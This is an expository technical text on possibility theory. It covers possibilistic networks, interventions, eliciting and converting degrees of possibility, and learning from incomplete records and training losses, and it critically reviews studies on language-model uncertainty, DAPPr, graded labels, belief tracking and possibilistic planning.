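Converting formulas into a network requires an order for the variables. For each variable in turn, the procedure of Benferhat and colleagues (2002) removes redundant formulas, takes as the variable's parents the remaining variables that share a formula with it, and fills in its table from the formulas' certainties. The resulting min-based network is always coherent and represents exactly the same joint distribution as the formulas.

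The graph's arrows may differ from the original network's, depending on the order of the variables. Suppose we start with the five formulas for the disease network and put the disease first in the order. "No disease" at 0.6 and "no fever, or disease" at 0.4 together imply "no fever" at 0.4, so the formula that linked disease and fever reduces to one about fever alone. The new graph has an arrow from the test to the disease, and fever has no arrows. A different order restores the arrows from disease to fever and test, but the entry for "no fever given disease" is now 1. Benferhat and colleagues leave open how to find the order that gives the simplest graph.

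*Graphical readings of possibilistic logic bases* (Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, 2013) describes building a product-based network by splitting off one variable at a time. Its example grades wishes instead of beliefs. Someone wants either to lie in the sun or to go windsurfing, which takes wind and sea. On a sunny, windy day, a place by the sea has degree 1 and a place inland 2/3. On a sunny, calm day, these degrees are reversed. Without sun, the sea makes no difference. For each kind of weather, the higher of the two degrees becomes the degree of that weather alone. Dividing both degrees by it gives the table for the sea, whose parents are therefore sun and wind. The procedure then repeats with the next variable.

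### Forcing a value instead of observing it

A network can store the distribution with an arrow from the test to the disease, but it would then give misleading predictions about what happens if someone tampers with the test. Predicting that correctly requires a causal network, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

Suppose a technician contaminates the sample so that the test must come out positive. In the min-based network, observing a positive test gives N(D) = 0.7, but a forced positive should leave the doctor's earlier belief unchanged at N(no disease) = 0.6. Pearl writes such an intervention as do(positive) and handles it by removing every arrow into the forced variable. Without the arrow from disease to test, the test is positive whatever the patient's condition, so it gives no evidence about the disease. Benferhat and Tabia study this operation for min-based networks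 in *Min-based causal possibilistic networks*. A positive result that the doctor saw before the tampering still counts as evidence.

Benferhat and Tabia also try to get the same result by revising the joint distribution with a min-based form of Jeffrey's rule. The rule requires beliefs conditional on the revised claims to stay the same, which can be impossible when conditioning uses the minimum. In their example, a dentist gives "cavity with infection" a degree of 0.8 and "cavity without infection" 0.6, then learns from surveys that "cavity" should have only 0.2. Both degrees drop to 0.2, and the degree of "no infection" given a cavity rises from 0.6 to 1. No other distribution can keep it at 0.6, since that would need a joint degree of 0.6, above the 0.2 now allowed for cavities.

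They show that this problem does not arise for interventions. The rule gives "positive test and disease" the old degree of the disease, 0.4, gives "positive test and no disease" the old degree of its absence, 1, and gives a negative test 0. None of the old degrees is too high to fit, so there is exactly one solution.

They also state that this solution always equals the one from cutting the arrows, but the disease network is a counterexample. Both methods leave the disease at 0.4, but they give different results for fever. Cutting the arrow leaves the fever table unchanged, so a healthy patient with a fever still has degree 0.6. In the joint distribution, the minimum gives a healthy patient with a positive test degree 0.3 with or without a fever. This removes the 0.6, and both cases are fully possible given that combination. When the rule raises the combination to 1, a healthy patient with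 a fever therefore also rises to 1. With the product, the two states have degrees 0.18 and 0.3, so their ratio is still 0.6 and the two methods give the same result.

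## How are the degrees obtained from experts and from data?

The doctor set the degrees in her network by judgement, and ten numbers were enough for three variables. A network of fifty variables needs many more, and a neural network that labels photographs has no expert to set a degree for each output. Degrees can also come from frequencies, incomplete records and the losses of a trained network.

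### Asking an expert

The easiest thing to ask an expert for is a ranking. The mechanic, for example, sorts the causes into "unsurprising", "odd" and "very odd". This is enough for a single list, but a min-based network compares entries from different tables, so "odd" must mean the same level in every table. The doctor must also decide whether a sick patient without a fever would surprise her more than a healthy patient with a positive test. The number of such questions grows quickly with the number of tables.

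An expert can also say how certain she is of a few claims. Suppose the mechanic is fully certain that a repair will take between 1 and 8 hours, certain to degree 0.9 that it will take 2 to 5, and certain to degree 0.5 that it will take 2.5 to 4. As with the car, each statement caps the possibility of values outside its range at 1 minus its certainty. Three hours gets degree 1, four and a half hours 0.5, six hours 0.1 and ten hours 0.

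If she means her certainties as minimum probabilities, this procedure is safe only because her ranges are nested. Suppose she instead says that the fault is electrical with a probability of at least 0.7, and that it is the battery or the fuel with a probability of at least 0.6. The caps are then 0.3 for the fuel and 0.4 for the starter, so the minimum rule makes the battery certain to degree 0.6. But her statements guarantee a probability of only 0.3 for the battery, because they also hold in a garage where the probabilities are 0.3 for the battery, 0.4 for the starter and 0.3 for the fuel.

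In the most detailed method, the expert gives a lower and an upper probability for each cause. Suppose she answers 0.4 to 0.7 for the battery, 0.2 to 0.5 for the starter and 0 to 0.3 for the fuel. Two causes have positive lower bounds, which no possibility distribution allows. The narrowest distribution that contains her intervals and keeps the battery as the most possible cause is 1, 0.6 and 0.3. It widens the battery's range to 0.4–1 and the starter's to 0–0.6. If she can give such intervals, it is usually better to keep them than to convert them to a possibility distribution.

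### Asking a language model

Researchers have started asking language models the same questions. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of asking in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. For probability intervals, the model gives a lower and an upper probability for each answer, and a program repeats the question until the lower probabilities sum to at most 1. For credal sets, the model gives ordinary probabilities in five separate runs, and the lowest and highest values form the interval. For possibility, the model scores how plausible its answer is and how plausible it is that some other answer is correct.

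The two possibility scores may not include a 1, so the program divides both by the larger one and uses the smaller result as the measure of uncertainty. A model that gives its answer 0.9 and "something else" 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.33, which is the gap between Π and N for the answer. The measure is symmetric, however, so a model that gives its answer 0.3 and "something else" 0.9 also gets 0.33, even though these scores indicate that its answer is probably wrong.

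A synthetic test separated two kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5 mini had to work out a letter-scrambling rule from examples in which the researchers had randomly put some letters in lower case. More examples reduce what the model doesn't know, but the random lower case is noise that it cannot remove. With 80 examples and increasing noise, the scores from intervals and credal sets stayed flat, as they should, while the possibility scores changed somewhat. With fixed noise and more examples, the interval score fell in step with the error rate, and the possibility score also fell. When the model was simply asked for its confidence, its answers did not reflect the improvement.

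For real questions, Yang and colleagues sampled 200 at a time from three sets and repeated the test five times. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, while MAQA and AmbigQA are open-ended, and the researchers kept only the open-ended questions with a single correct answer. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both models from 2025. "Top four" is an earlier method in which the model lists four answers with confidences and the program uses the first.

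| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | MAQA | AmbigQA | Gemini: MMLU-Pro | MAQA | AmbigQA | Average rank of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 2.33 |
| credal sets | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| top four | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| possibility | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 3.67 |
| plain confidence | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 4.17 |

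Possibility scores beat plain confidence on multiple choice with both models, but lost to it in three of the four open-ended comparisons, once by a very small margin. These results go against the researchers' recommendation to use possibility scores for open-ended questions, where the list of candidate answers may be incomplete and "none of these" needs its own score. The symmetric measure may hurt possibility scores on these questions. Intervals took about as much computation as possibility scores and did better overall. The test measures only the order of the scores, so a model could report degrees that are all far too low and do just as well. The results therefore support reading the scores as a ranking, but not as bounds on a probability.

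### Converting probabilities

Often somebody already has a probability distribution and wants a possibility distribution that goes with it. There are several rules for this. The second mechanic's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become:

| Rule | Battery | Starter | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| tail sum | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| reversed betting rule | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The tail-sum rule gives each state a degree of possibility equal to its own probability plus the probabilities of all other states that are no more probable. The starter gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. No other conversion that keeps the order of the states gives tighter upper bounds. "Starter or fuel" has probability 0.4, so its possibility must be at least 0.4. That possibility is the larger of the two states' degrees, which is the starter's if the order is kept, so the starter's degree must be at least 0.4. The same argument sets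 a minimum for every state, and the rule assigns that minimum.

The conversion from probabilities also works for continuous quantities. For a normal distribution, the degree of a value is the probability of a value at least as far from the centre, so a value 1.96 standard deviations out gets 0.05. This degree is the ordinary two-sided p-value, which statisticians use to get possibility degrees with guaranteed error rates.

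The ratio rule divides every probability by the largest. It suits likelihoods, but it can give an event a possibility lower than its probability. Suppose one state has probability 0.3 and five others have 0.14 each. The ratio rule gives each of the five a possibility of 0.14/0.3 = 0.47, so the claim that one of the five is true also has possibility 0.47, although its probability is 0.7. The tail-sum rule gives each of the five 0.7, so the claim has possibility 0.7. The problem does not arise for "starter or fuel" with the second mechanic's numbers, where the ratio rule gives a possibility of 0.5 and the probability is 0.4.

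*Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data* (Baaj and Marquis, 2026) uses the third rule. This rule is the inverse of Dubois and colleagues' betting rule, in which a person who has to bet splits her weights equally. To find a state's degree, one compares its probability with that of every state, itself included, and adds up the smaller value from each comparison. For the starter, this gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. The bounds are valid but looser than the tail sums, and the original probabilities can be recovered exactly.

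All three rules treat the probabilities as known. If 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 were estimated from ten cars, they are rough, and the tail sums may be lower than the true frequencies. It is safer to convert every distribution that is plausible given the ten cars and keep the highest degree for each cause.

### What goes wrong after conversion

Anyone who knows that 1, 0.4 and 0.1 are tail sums can recover the original probabilities by subtracting neighbouring degrees. Someone who reads them as bounds loses much of this information and knows only that the starter's probability, originally 0.3, is between 0 and 0.4. Equal probabilities all get degree 1, as with the well-tested coin.

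The other loss appears in calculations with the degrees. Suppose the garage's records split the battery faults into three kinds with probability 0.2 each. The starter, at 0.3, is now the most probable single entry, so tail sums give it degree 1, each battery fault 0.7 and the fuel 0.1. Merging the battery faults by taking the maximum leaves the battery at 0.7 and the starter at 1. If the mechanic had added the three probabilities before converting, the battery would have 1 and the starter 0.4. Both versions bound the true probabilities, but they lead to accepting different causes. The ratio rule and the reversed betting rule also rank the starter first if the conversion comes before the merging. So marginalising, which means summing over a detail to drop it, does not commute with any of the three conversions.

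The order of conversion and conditioning can change the result. If the battery turns out to be sound, the probabilities of the starter and the fuel become 0.75 and 0.25, which convert to tail sums of 1 and 0.25. Converting first and then conditioning with the product gives the same degrees, 0.4/0.4 = 1 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, whereas conditioning with the minimum leaves the fuel at 0.1. If the starter turns out to be sound instead, the fuel's probability rises to 0.1/0.7 = 0.14, but its converted degree stays at 0.1 under both versions of conditioning, so it no longer bounds the probability. Under the ratio rule, the order never matters when conditioning uses the product, but the degrees are not reliable bounds even before conditioning.

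Converting a Bayesian network table by table has the same problem. Suppose two unrelated cars each have a probability of 0.6 for a dead battery and 0.4 for something else. The tail sums for each car are 1 and 0.4. The chain rule, with either the minimum or the product, gives "something else" in at least one car a possibility of 0.4, although its probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. It is safer to marginalise and condition with probabilities and convert at the end, but this gives up the faster calculations that made possibilistic networks attractive.

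### Learning a network from incomplete records

Records often lack the detail needed to fill in a probability table. Suppose that, of ten job sheets, four list "battery", three list "electrical" (the battery or the starter) and three are blank. We can count the sheets that allow each cause, treating a blank sheet as allowing all of them. All ten allow the battery, six allow the starter and three allow the fuel, which gives 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the first mechanic's degrees. The usual probabilistic methods for filling in gaps assume that the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. Counting does not require this assumption, and the share for each cause is an upper bound on how often it occurred in those ten cars.

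The sheets in this example are nested, from "battery" to "electrical" to blank. If ten sheets instead each named a single fault, six the battery, three the starter and one the fuel, the shares would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. None of these is 1, so one would have to divide them by the largest. This is the ratio rule, whose bounds are unreliable. The method works best when the records are vague and agree with one another.

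In the 1990s, Jörg Gebhardt and Rudolf Kruse worked out how to build whole possibilistic networks from such records. Suppose ten sheets describe two variables, the type of fault (electrical or mechanical) and the headlights (dim or normal):

- four say electrical and dim
- two say electrical, with the headlights left blank
- three say mechanical and normal
- one says normal, with the fault left blank

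Six sheets allow "electrical and dim", three allow "electrical and normal", four allow "mechanical and normal" and none allows "mechanical and dim". Dividing each count by six gives degrees of 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0. In a min-based network with an arrow from fault to headlights, the fault table assigns degree 1 to electrical and 0.67 to mechanical. Given an electrical fault, dim lights have degree 1 and normal lights 0.5. Given a mechanical fault, normal lights have degree 1 and dim lights 0.

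Counting the sheets for the fault alone would give a different table, because seven allow an electrical fault and four allow a mechanical one, a ratio of 0.57 instead of 0.67. This is the marginalising problem again, and a network has to use the maximum of the joint degrees because that is what its calculations return. The zero is also a concern, because ten sheets are poor evidence that a car with a mechanical fault can never have dim lights, and no later evidence can raise a degree of 0.

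The program must also choose which arrows to draw. One common measure is how much narrower the joint distribution is than the two separate ones. To find a distribution's width, the program counts the states whose degree reaches each level between 0 and 1, takes the base-2 logarithm of each count and averages over the levels. Here each variable has a width of 0.67, for a total of 1.33, and the joint distribution has a width of 0.96. The arrow's value is the difference, 0.37 bits. The program computes this for each pair of variables and links the pairs with the highest values first, much as programs do for Bayesian networks.

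The evaluation of the finished network is weaker. Christian Borgelt and Kruse add up the degrees that the network gives to the recorded cases and prefer the lower total. Because degrees combine by the minimum, leaving out an arrow can raise them but never lower them, so a lower total means a closer fit to the joint distribution. A sheet with a blank allows several states, so they compute the total three times, using the lowest, average and highest degrees each sheet allows. With the lowest degrees, the headlight network scores 7.5 with the arrow and 8.0 without it. But the score is computed from the same records used for learning, so adding arrows can never worsen it, and it does not measure whether the network predicts the next car correctly.

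### Degrees from a training loss

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network fits its examples. With the usual loss for classification, the exponential of minus the total loss is the probability that the network gives to all the correct labels together, which is the likelihood of that parameter setting. Dividing it by the highest likelihood that any setting achieves gives a relative likelihood, which is a possibility distribution over settings. If the lowest total loss is 10, settings with losses of 10, 11 and 13 have degrees of 1, 0.37 and 0.05.

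The possibility of a prediction is the highest of these degrees among the settings that lead to it (the supremum, when there are infinitely many). Suppose that for a new photograph the first setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other two both give 0.6. The prediction "cat, 0.6" then has possibility 0.37. A Bayesian would instead average over the settings, which is intractable for a large network and so must be approximated.

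The supremum is also intractable to compute exactly. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, by Yao Ni and colleagues, proposes a shortcut called DAPPr, which assumes that a large network can fit any label for one training example without fitting the others any worse. The formula then no longer depends on the rest of the data, and the possibility of a prediction for a training photograph is the probability it gives to the correct label. For a photograph of a cat, a prediction that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 has a possibility degree of 0.7.

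Ni and colleagues checked the assumption by fine-tuning a network with a random label on one example. In a typical case, the loss on the other examples changed by about 0.25, against a total of about 320, which they call negligible. The change is negligible relative to 320, but a degree depends on the difference between two losses, not their ratio, and a difference of 0.25 multiplies a degree by 0.78.

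A second network then learns to output such a distribution in one pass. It produces a number above 1 for each class. Each class's share of the total is its probability in the most possible prediction, and a larger total makes the degrees fall faster away from that prediction. With 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the most possible prediction is 75% cat, and an even split has degree 0.35. With 12 and 4, the most possible prediction is the same, but the even split has degree 0.12. DAPPr measures epistemic uncertainty as the number of classes divided by the total, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.125 in the second.

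Training finds the prediction at which the network's degree most exceeds the target and lowers the degree at that prediction. If the network's numbers for a photograph of a cat are 6 for cat and 2 for the other class, this prediction is 71% cat, where the network gives degree 0.97 and the target is 0.71. Training does not penalize a degree below the target, so the network could become arbitrarily confident. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty on the numbers for wrong classes. They motivate the penalty by the principle of not committing to more than the evidence supports, but it does not follow from the possibilistic posterior.

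The network also can't express complete ignorance, which is the state that possibility theory handles best. Each number it outputs is above 1, so it can't give every prediction degree 1.

### What DAPPr gained

The tests used standard image sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and CUB has 200 bird species. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured how well a network's epistemic uncertainty separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, on a scale up to 100. The competing methods include ensembles of separately trained networks and several versions of evidential deep learning, which also outputs one number per class but uses the numbers in a probability model.

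| Test | DAPPr | Best other single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.0 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, spotting house numbers | 91.7 | 91.2 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.9 | 69.9 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100, spotting house numbers | 73.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100, spotting TinyImageNet pictures | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| birds, accuracy | 56.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| birds, spotting pictures of places | 59.4 | 55.7 | 47.2 |
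| TinyImageNet, accuracy | 58.2 | 58.3 | 63.8 |

DAPPr did best on the bird pictures, where a single network beat an ensemble of ten, and on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 63.7% for the next best method. Its lead on ordinary CIFAR-10 is tiny. On CIFAR-100, a recent evidential method is better at spotting unfamiliar pictures. Ensembles are more accurate on both CIFAR sets and on TinyImageNet, but training them takes several times as much computation. DAPPr takes about as long to train as an ordinary network: 37 seconds per pass through a set of dog photographs, compared with 36.

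The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on about 5,000 school-level science questions. DAPPr answered 89.5% of 500 test questions correctly and the best evidential method 88.7%, a gap of about four questions. The gains were larger in recognizing questions from other collections. On a scale where 50 is guessing, DAPPr scored 90, 95 and 90 on three collections, the best evidential method 89, 94 and 84, and ordinary fine-tuning 60, 53 and 64. But DAPPr's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 3.1 points, compared with 2.3 for the evidential method and 11.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

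It is hard to tell how much of this is due to possibility theory. Without the penalty on wrong classes, accuracy on the birds fell from 56.0% to 49.6%, and the average score for spotting unfamiliar pictures fell from 72 to 54. The same penalty reduced an evidential network's accuracy to below 1%, so it would not improve every method. The penalty's strength also needs tuning, since the chosen values differ by a factor of 500 between data sets. In favour of the theory, DAPPr's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the researchers trained it on more of CIFAR-100, while that of the basic evidential network sometimes rose. But the target for each training photograph does not depend on how many others there are, so the steady fall must come from how the network generalizes.

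### Training on graded labels

The experts' degrees can also serve as training labels. An annotator who can't decide between two classes may give one a degree of 1 and the other 0.8, and the network should learn from these degrees without anyone having to make up probabilities.

Baaj and Marquis turn each such label into a set of acceptable predictions. A prediction is acceptable if it lies between N and Π for every claim and ranks the classes in the same order as the label. If the network's prediction is already acceptable, training doesn't adjust it. Otherwise the target is the nearest acceptable prediction, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. If the label is the mechanic's 1, 0.6 and 0.3, a prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is acceptable, but 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 is not. The target for the second prediction is almost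 exactly 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with the battery slightly ahead. The simpler alternative is to convert the label once, by the betting rule, and always train towards 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1.

On artificial data with 20 classes, the moving target gave better accuracy in 35 of 36 settings. The gap was largest with few examples and vague labels, reaching 87% versus 53% in the most extreme case. The betting rule explains much of the gap, because if the runner-up has degree 0.95, the fixed target gives the correct class only 0.05 more probability than the runner-up, which is a weak training signal. However, the correct class was always the only one with degree 1, so it could have been read directly from the labels and used for ordinary training. The experiment did not include that comparison.

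The results were closer in a test on human judgements. The ChaosNLI collection contains pairs of sentences for which many people voted on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When trained on all the examples, networks reached 50.0% accuracy with the moving target, 49.6% with the fixed target and 50.5% with the raw vote shares. The moving target's result differs from each of the other two by only one or two of the 314 test items. When the researchers trained and selected the networks on ambiguous examples only, the moving target led with 46.8%, against 42.1% for the fixed target and 43.2% for vote shares. It came first in 15 of the 27 combinations of training, selection and test sets, but these combinations share data, so they are not independent trials.

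The labels in this test came from the ratio rule, which fits badly with a method that treats degrees as upper bounds on probability. If 80 of 100 people choose one class and 10 choose each of the other two, the labels are 1, 0.125 and 0.125. An acceptable prediction must give the leading class at least 0.875, which is more than the share of people who chose it, and the fixed target gives it 0.92. Both the acceptable predictions and the fixed target are therefore overconfident on easy items. Tail sums would have avoided this by giving labels of 1, 0.2 and 0.2.

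### A language model without probabilities

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then choosing one. *Toward a Possibilistic Language Model* (Jah, 2026) proposes replacing these probabilities with degrees of possibility. A degree of 0 would rule a token out, which the usual formula cannot do because it always gives every token some probability. The model would represent tokens as points in space and use the minimum rule to lower each token's degree according to its distance from what the context calls for. It would then choose the most central of the remaining tokens instead of the most probable.

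The proposal assumes that distance between these points tracks which words make sense in a context. Jah lists this as an open empirical question and the first thing to test. The promised protection against nonsensical tokens also depends on a condition that nobody has shown the model's layers would maintain. It would not cover false statements that the model had learned as facts. Hard exclusion is not new, since many existing systems already discard the least probable tokens before choosing. So far there is no trained model or experiment. Jah suggests starting with a model of about 125 million parameters, trained from scratch and compared with an ordinary one of similar size.

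## How are beliefs tracked over time?

Conditioning assumes that the state does not change as evidence arrives. Tracking a machine that wears out or a satellite that moves requires a second operation, prediction, which turns the degrees of possibility for one moment into degrees for the next. A tracking program alternates between predicting and conditioning on new observations. Probabilistic trackers, such as hidden Markov models and Kalman filters, alternate between the same two steps using sums and products.

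### A machine that may be wearing out

Suppose a machine is healthy, worn or broken, and its operator is sure that it starts out healthy. Each hour it can stay as it is or get worse, with these degrees of possibility:

| From | to healthy | to worn | to broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| worn | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A state is as possible in the next hour as the best way of getting there:

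π′(t) = max over s of min(π(s), π(t given s)).

Dubois and Prade write this step as a matrix multiplication in which maximum replaces addition and minimum replaces multiplication. The product-based version multiplies the two degrees instead of taking their minimum. Every row of the table contains a 1, so some state always has degree 1.

After one hour, the degrees of possibility are 1 for healthy, 0.6 for worn and 0.2 for broken. By the end of the second hour, the machine could have broken directly, in either hour, with degree 0.2. It could also have worn out first and then broken, with degree min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6 using the minimum or 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 using the product. The operator then hears a grinding noise, which is compatible with a healthy machine to degree 0.3, a worn one to degree 1 and a broken one to degree 0.8.

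| | Min: healthy | worn | broken | Product: healthy | worn | broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| after one hour | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| after two hours | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| combined with the noise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| rescaled | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 |

With the minimum, "worn" and "broken" tie. A broken machine requires two surprising changes and fits the noise slightly less well, but the minimum keeps only the lowest of these degrees, 0.6, which is also the lowest for a worn machine. The operator is certain to degree 0.7 that something is wrong but can't tell whether the machine is worn or broken. The product takes all three degrees into account, so "worn" gets necessity 0.44.

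Dubois and Prade outline a way to break such ties without a numerical scale, which they propose for proofs in possibilistic logic. The method keeps the whole list of degrees and compares two lists by their lowest entries, then by the next lowest if those are equal, and so on. Here "worn" has the list 0.6, 1, 1 and "broken" has 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, so "worn" ranks higher. The drawback is that the lists get longer every hour.

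More evidence can also break the tie. If the operator hears the noise again in the third hour, the minimum gives 0.3, 1 and 0.8. Further noises change nothing under the minimum, but under the product the possibility of a healthy machine falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and then to 0.045. As with the mechanic's ten clues, the choice between the two rules depends on whether the noises are independent or all come from one loose panel.

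A more serious problem appears when nobody listens to the machine. Updating with the minimum then gives possibilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.6 after two hours and after two thousand, so the operator remains certain to degree 0.4 that the machine is healthy. The product settles just as quickly, at 1, 0.6 and 0.42. In a probabilistic model with a 5% chance of wear per hour, the probability that the machine is still healthy falls below 1% within a hundred hours, because the chances of wear beginning in each hour add up. Possibility theory takes the maximum instead of a sum, so it uses only the most possible history, which is still the one where the machine stayed healthy. For wear to become more credible with age, the model's state has to include the machine's age.

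### A finite number of beliefs

The machine's tables contain seven possibility levels (0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1), and a min-based tracker can produce only those. The product-based tracker produced new levels of 0.42, 0.336 and 0.56 within two hours.

With k levels and n states, there are kⁿ ways to assign a level to each state. At least one state must have the top level, which rules out the (k − 1)ⁿ assignments that use only the lower ones. The number of possible beliefs is therefore

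kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ.

Three levels and four states give 81 − 16 = 65 possible beliefs, and the machine has 343 − 216 = 127. A probabilistic tracker for the same machine has infinitely many possible beliefs, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

This matters when a program has to plan without seeing the true state. Its best action depends on its belief, so a complete plan must include an action for every belief it might hold. With 127 possible beliefs, the program can treat each one as an ordinary state and fill in a table. Probabilistic planners have to approximate, except on very small problems.

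The number of possible beliefs still grows quickly with the number of states. Three levels and twenty states allow about 3.5 billion. Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Possibilistic Planning Using Decision Diagrams*, reduce this number by splitting the belief into parts. In their example, a rover explores an area with rocks that may be good or bad. If no rock affects another and each has its own sensor reading, the belief about all the rocks is exactly the minimum of the beliefs about each. Three levels allow five possible beliefs about a single rock, so ten rocks have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, combinations. Without the split, a program would have to grade 1,024 combinations of good and bad rocks, and the number of possible beliefs would have hundreds of digits. A probabilistic belief splits up under similar conditions, but the probability for each rock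 still has infinitely many possible values.

### The planning experiments of 2014

Drougard and colleagues built a planner, PPUDD, on this idea. It stores its tables as decision diagrams, which are graphs that branch on one variable at a time and merge identical parts. The diagrams stay small because minimum and maximum create no new numbers, whereas sums and products keep creating them, which leaves few identical parts to merge.

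The researchers compared PPUDD with probabilistic planners on problems with known probabilities. They translated each problem into possibilities, solved the translation exactly with PPUDD, and then scored all the plans under the true probabilities.

In the navigation problem, a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal and has some probability of vanishing on each move. SPUDD, an exact probabilistic planner from 1999, ran out of memory on the sixth of eight problems. PPUDD solved all eight and was orders of magnitude faster.

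The quality of PPUDD's plans depended on the translation from probabilities to possibility degrees. One version replaced the larger of the two probabilities, surviving or vanishing, with 1 and kept the smaller. The resulting plans were short but dangerous, because every move that the robot will probably survive gets a survival degree of 1. PPUDD values a plan by its most possible good outcome, so it treats a 1% risk the same as a 40% risk. The other version gave vanishing a degree of 1 and kept the survival probability. Its plans reached the goal about as often as SPUDD's on the problems that SPUDD could solve. But this version compares routes only by their worst move, so it would prefer three moves that the robot survives 90% of the time (73% overall) to a single move that it survives 85% of the time.

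The rover problem gives a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock, a penalty of 10 for a bad one, and 10 for reaching the exit. Possibility theory can't add up rewards, so Drougard and colleagues had to add a variable that counts the rocks. They also simplified the sensor so that it gives no information beyond a certain distance. Of the two probabilistic planners, symbolic HSVI ran out of memory on the seventh problem and APPL on the eighth. With the same computing time, APPL's approximate solution of the exact model collected less reward than PPUDD's exact solution of the approximate model.

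That result is now mostly of historical interest. The comparison used rival planners from 1999 to 2010 and left out planners that sample possible futures, which could already handle problems with millions of states. Robotics has not widely adopted the approach either. Nikolova's master's thesis at Delft, *Reasoning Under Possibility in Open-World Robotics* (2025), still found few practical robots with possibility theory at the core of their reasoning.

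### Who said it, and when

A single distribution over states doesn't show where its degrees came from. Possibilistic logic keeps more of this information because it grades each statement separately. Dubois and Prade describe extensions in which a statement also carries a set of sources, a group of agents or a period of time.

Suppose a log shows that the machine was running from 8 to 12 o'clock. Under a rule in force from 10 to 14 o'clock, the guard is closed whenever the machine runs. The guard was therefore closed from 10 to 12, when both the log entry and the rule apply. If a camera also shows the guard closed from 12 to 13, the two periods combine, and the guard was closed from 10 to 13. Certainty levels don't add up in this way, since two separate supports at 0.4 still give only 0.4.

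Labels for agents work the same way, and they separate contradictions within one agent's beliefs from contradictions between agents. If one inspector believes that the machine is worn and another believes that it isn't, each is consistent, but no state of the machine satisfies both beliefs. A program with labelled statements can keep both and list who holds which. Labels can also be combined with levels, as in "at least these two inspectors believe, to degree 0.7 or more, that the machine is worn".

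Nikolova's robot keeps a possibility distribution for each object and attribute, labelled with a time step. It receives descriptions of four images in an unknown order and must work out the most plausible order. It merges old and new degrees by a weighted average, so a degree lowered by an early mistake can recover. But Nikolova says that only the order of the degrees matters, while an average also depends on the distances between them, so changing the numbers without changing their order could change which object the robot identifies.

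Similar ideas appear in programming languages for agents. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style, a program stores what it believes, what it wants and which plans it has committed to. *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework*, by Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues, extends one such language, CAN, to uncertain beliefs. The agent splits its beliefs into separate parts, such as its office hours, the fuel in its car and the weather. Each part can use its own theory of uncertainty, including possibility theory. The split also saves memory, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts in a part.

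Within a part, every state has a whole-number weight, and new evidence adds to the weights of the states that fit it. If "the machine is worn" has weight 3 and "the guard is open" has weight 2, a worn machine with an open guard has weight 5. Worn with the guard closed has 3, sound with the guard open has 2, and sound with the guard closed has 0. By the same maximum rule, a claim has the weight of its highest-weighted state, and the agent believes a claim that outweighs its negation. Here the agent believes the machine is worn, because "worn" has weight 5 and "sound" has weight 2. This is Spohn's order-of-magnitude calculus in a different notation.

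### Taking evidence back

Suppose the operator learns that the grinding noise came from the machine next door. If she used the product, she can undo the update by dividing 0.5, 1 and 0.56 by the noise's degrees of 0.3, 1 and 0.8 and rescaling, which returns 1, 0.6 and 0.42. If she used the minimum, she can't recover her earlier degrees, because 1, 0.6 and 0.6 would have led to the same 0.3, 1 and 1 as 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

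Even division can't restore a state that the evidence had reduced to 0, and it works only if the machine has not had time to change state since the evidence arrived. An hour after the noise, the product gives "broken" a degree of 0.7, which comes entirely from the worn state, so the earlier 0.56 is lost. An operator who wants to withdraw older evidence has to repeat the calculation from her log without it. The usual probabilistic trackers also require this.

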